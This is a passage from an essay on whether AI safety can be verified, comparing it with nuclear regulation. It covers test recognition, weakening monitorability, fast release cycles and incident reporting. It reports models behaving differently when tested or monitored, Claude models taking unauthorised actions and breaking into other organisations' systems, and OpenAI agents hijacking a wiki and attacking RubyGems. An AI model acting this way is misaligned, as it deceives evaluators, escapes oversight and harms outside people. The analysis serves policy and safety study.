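LOFT's temperature sensors also distorted what they measured, but engineers could repeat a test without them and see the difference. To compare a model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour when it is sure the same situation is real, researchers would have to create that situation without the model noticing that they had. Volkswagen's diesel software is a closer precedent, because it recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. But people had deliberately written it to do this, and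 researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road.

Some invented numbers show how badly this can mislead. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. It recognises 99.9 per cent of tests and always recognises real use. In 30,000 tests, it mistakes about 30 for real use. The chance that it behaves well in all 30 is

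0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

So the model has roughly a three-in-four chance of a perfect record. By the 3/r rule, a perfect record over 30,000 tests should give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, but the true rate in use is a hundred times higher. Running more tests would help, but a new model that is better at spotting tests could cancel the gain.

This possibility already makes real results harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by AISI. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from improved training or from the models' awareness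 that they were being evaluated. Both explanations fit the test results, but only improved training would suggest that the models will also behave better in real use.

Test recognition was also the main point of disagreement when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The August risk report lists among its limitations that recognition may be more common than the company believes.

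Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems. A model that behaves well whenever it believes the stakes are real could still do harm when it wrongly believes they are not.

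Monitoring a model in real use avoids artificial tests. Developers often have a second AI review the model's actions and written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, models also sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. Monitoring can still catch a model that doesn't know about it or doesn't adapt to it, but it can't fully replace a trustworthy test.

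### Models change faster than studies finish

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. When METR's review of the risk report appeared in October, the July models it covered were three months old, and Mythos 5.1 had been out for seven weeks.

Evaluators work to the same timetable. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. That would have required even harder tasks, which take time to build. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also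 getting harder to measure.

Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and treat it as expired when those assumptions stop being true. They also want auditors to look beyond public releases. Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased model, more capable than Mythos 5, when the company disclosed it in August. A check only at release would have come too late to prevent any harm inside the company.

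Frequent releases are less of a problem for research on methods. For nine years, researchers have used the ACAS Xu networks to improve verification tools, and a good method for detecting a model that holds back in training might also work on its successors. Anthropic makes a similar assumption when it cites experience with earlier models as evidence that the latest ones are not severely misaligned. That assumption is reasonable if the new models resemble the old ones. But Littlewood and Strigini warned that past successes with ordinary software are weak evidence that a new product will have a very low failure rate, and the same applies to AI models.

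### Learning from incidents

Organisations do change their practices in response to findings about AI, sometimes quickly. After its August incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests, and it resumed most testing about two months later. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and rethought their design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also describes changes the company made within a month.

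A nuclear rulemaking would have taken years, but the new rule would have applied to every plant. These changes bind only the organisation that made them. Other developers can ignore the lesson, and the organisation can later drop the changes.

The incident records also depend on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It found a fourth in transcripts it had missed and came across only while collecting material to share with METR, so outside scrutiny helped prompt the discovery. In response, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

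Other incidents took longer to come out. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to coordinate their work. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before disclosing it. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) says independent researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May.

California's reporting duty should help, and the state will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year from 2027. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For example, a company that loses control of a model has to report it under that heading only if someone is killed or injured. Many of the 2026 break-ins may fall outside the definition.

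### Rules first, or evidence first?

Nuclear power didn't meet all seven conditions at the start either. The AEC adopted its emergency cooling rule before LOFT had run a nuclear test and before the NRC's research office existed. The rule gave regulators and companies a reason to pay for experiments, and the institutions that made good use of the results developed once it was in place.

Supporters of early approval rules for AI can make the same argument. A company that needs a licence has to find the missing evidence or pay somebody else to find it. A regulator can demand access and incident records instead of negotiating for them. If every developer needs approval, a developer that stops to collect evidence is less likely to fall behind a rival that doesn't. The rule also wouldn't need a numerical limit like 2,200°F, since British offshore law set only a goal and the explosion research still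 followed.

The nuclear precedent is weaker where it relies on a known worst case. The AEC could write a deliberately pessimistic rule because physics limits how much heat a shut-down reactor can produce. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that a model is trying to do harm, then require the company to show that its safeguards would stop it. Under this approach, called AI control, the company wouldn't have to prove that the model is well behaved. But it would still need to know how capable the model is, and evaluators couldn't put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities.

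One reason to wait is that regulators might choose the wrong rule. American nuclear licensing kept researchers focused on large pipe breaks when small ones mattered more. An AI rule built around today's tests could also focus research on the wrong problems, and it would give companies a reason to train models to pass those tests. Cotra suspects that talk of auditing and verifying safety claims puts "the cart before the horse". She wants investigators to test many ideas about how people might lose control of AI, and to publish the evidence so that rival companies can copy what works and outside scientists can judge it. She expects the industry will eventually need shared standards, enforced everywhere, but thinks nobody yet knows enough to write them.

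Waiting to set a pass mark helps only if evidence arrives in the meantime. Anthropic redacted most of what its assessors found most useful because it might have helped competitors, and it will have the same reason to do so next year. Governments could require companies to provide evidence, access and incident reports before anyone sets a pass mark, and the European and Californian rules already do this in part. Both supporters of early rules and people who would rather wait could probably accept such a requirement.

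They would still disagree about whether a regulator should be able to stop a model on evidence like that in the October review. Refusing approval would have blocked models that the reviewers thought were probably low-risk, but granting it would have meant accepting a safety argument they considered inadequate.
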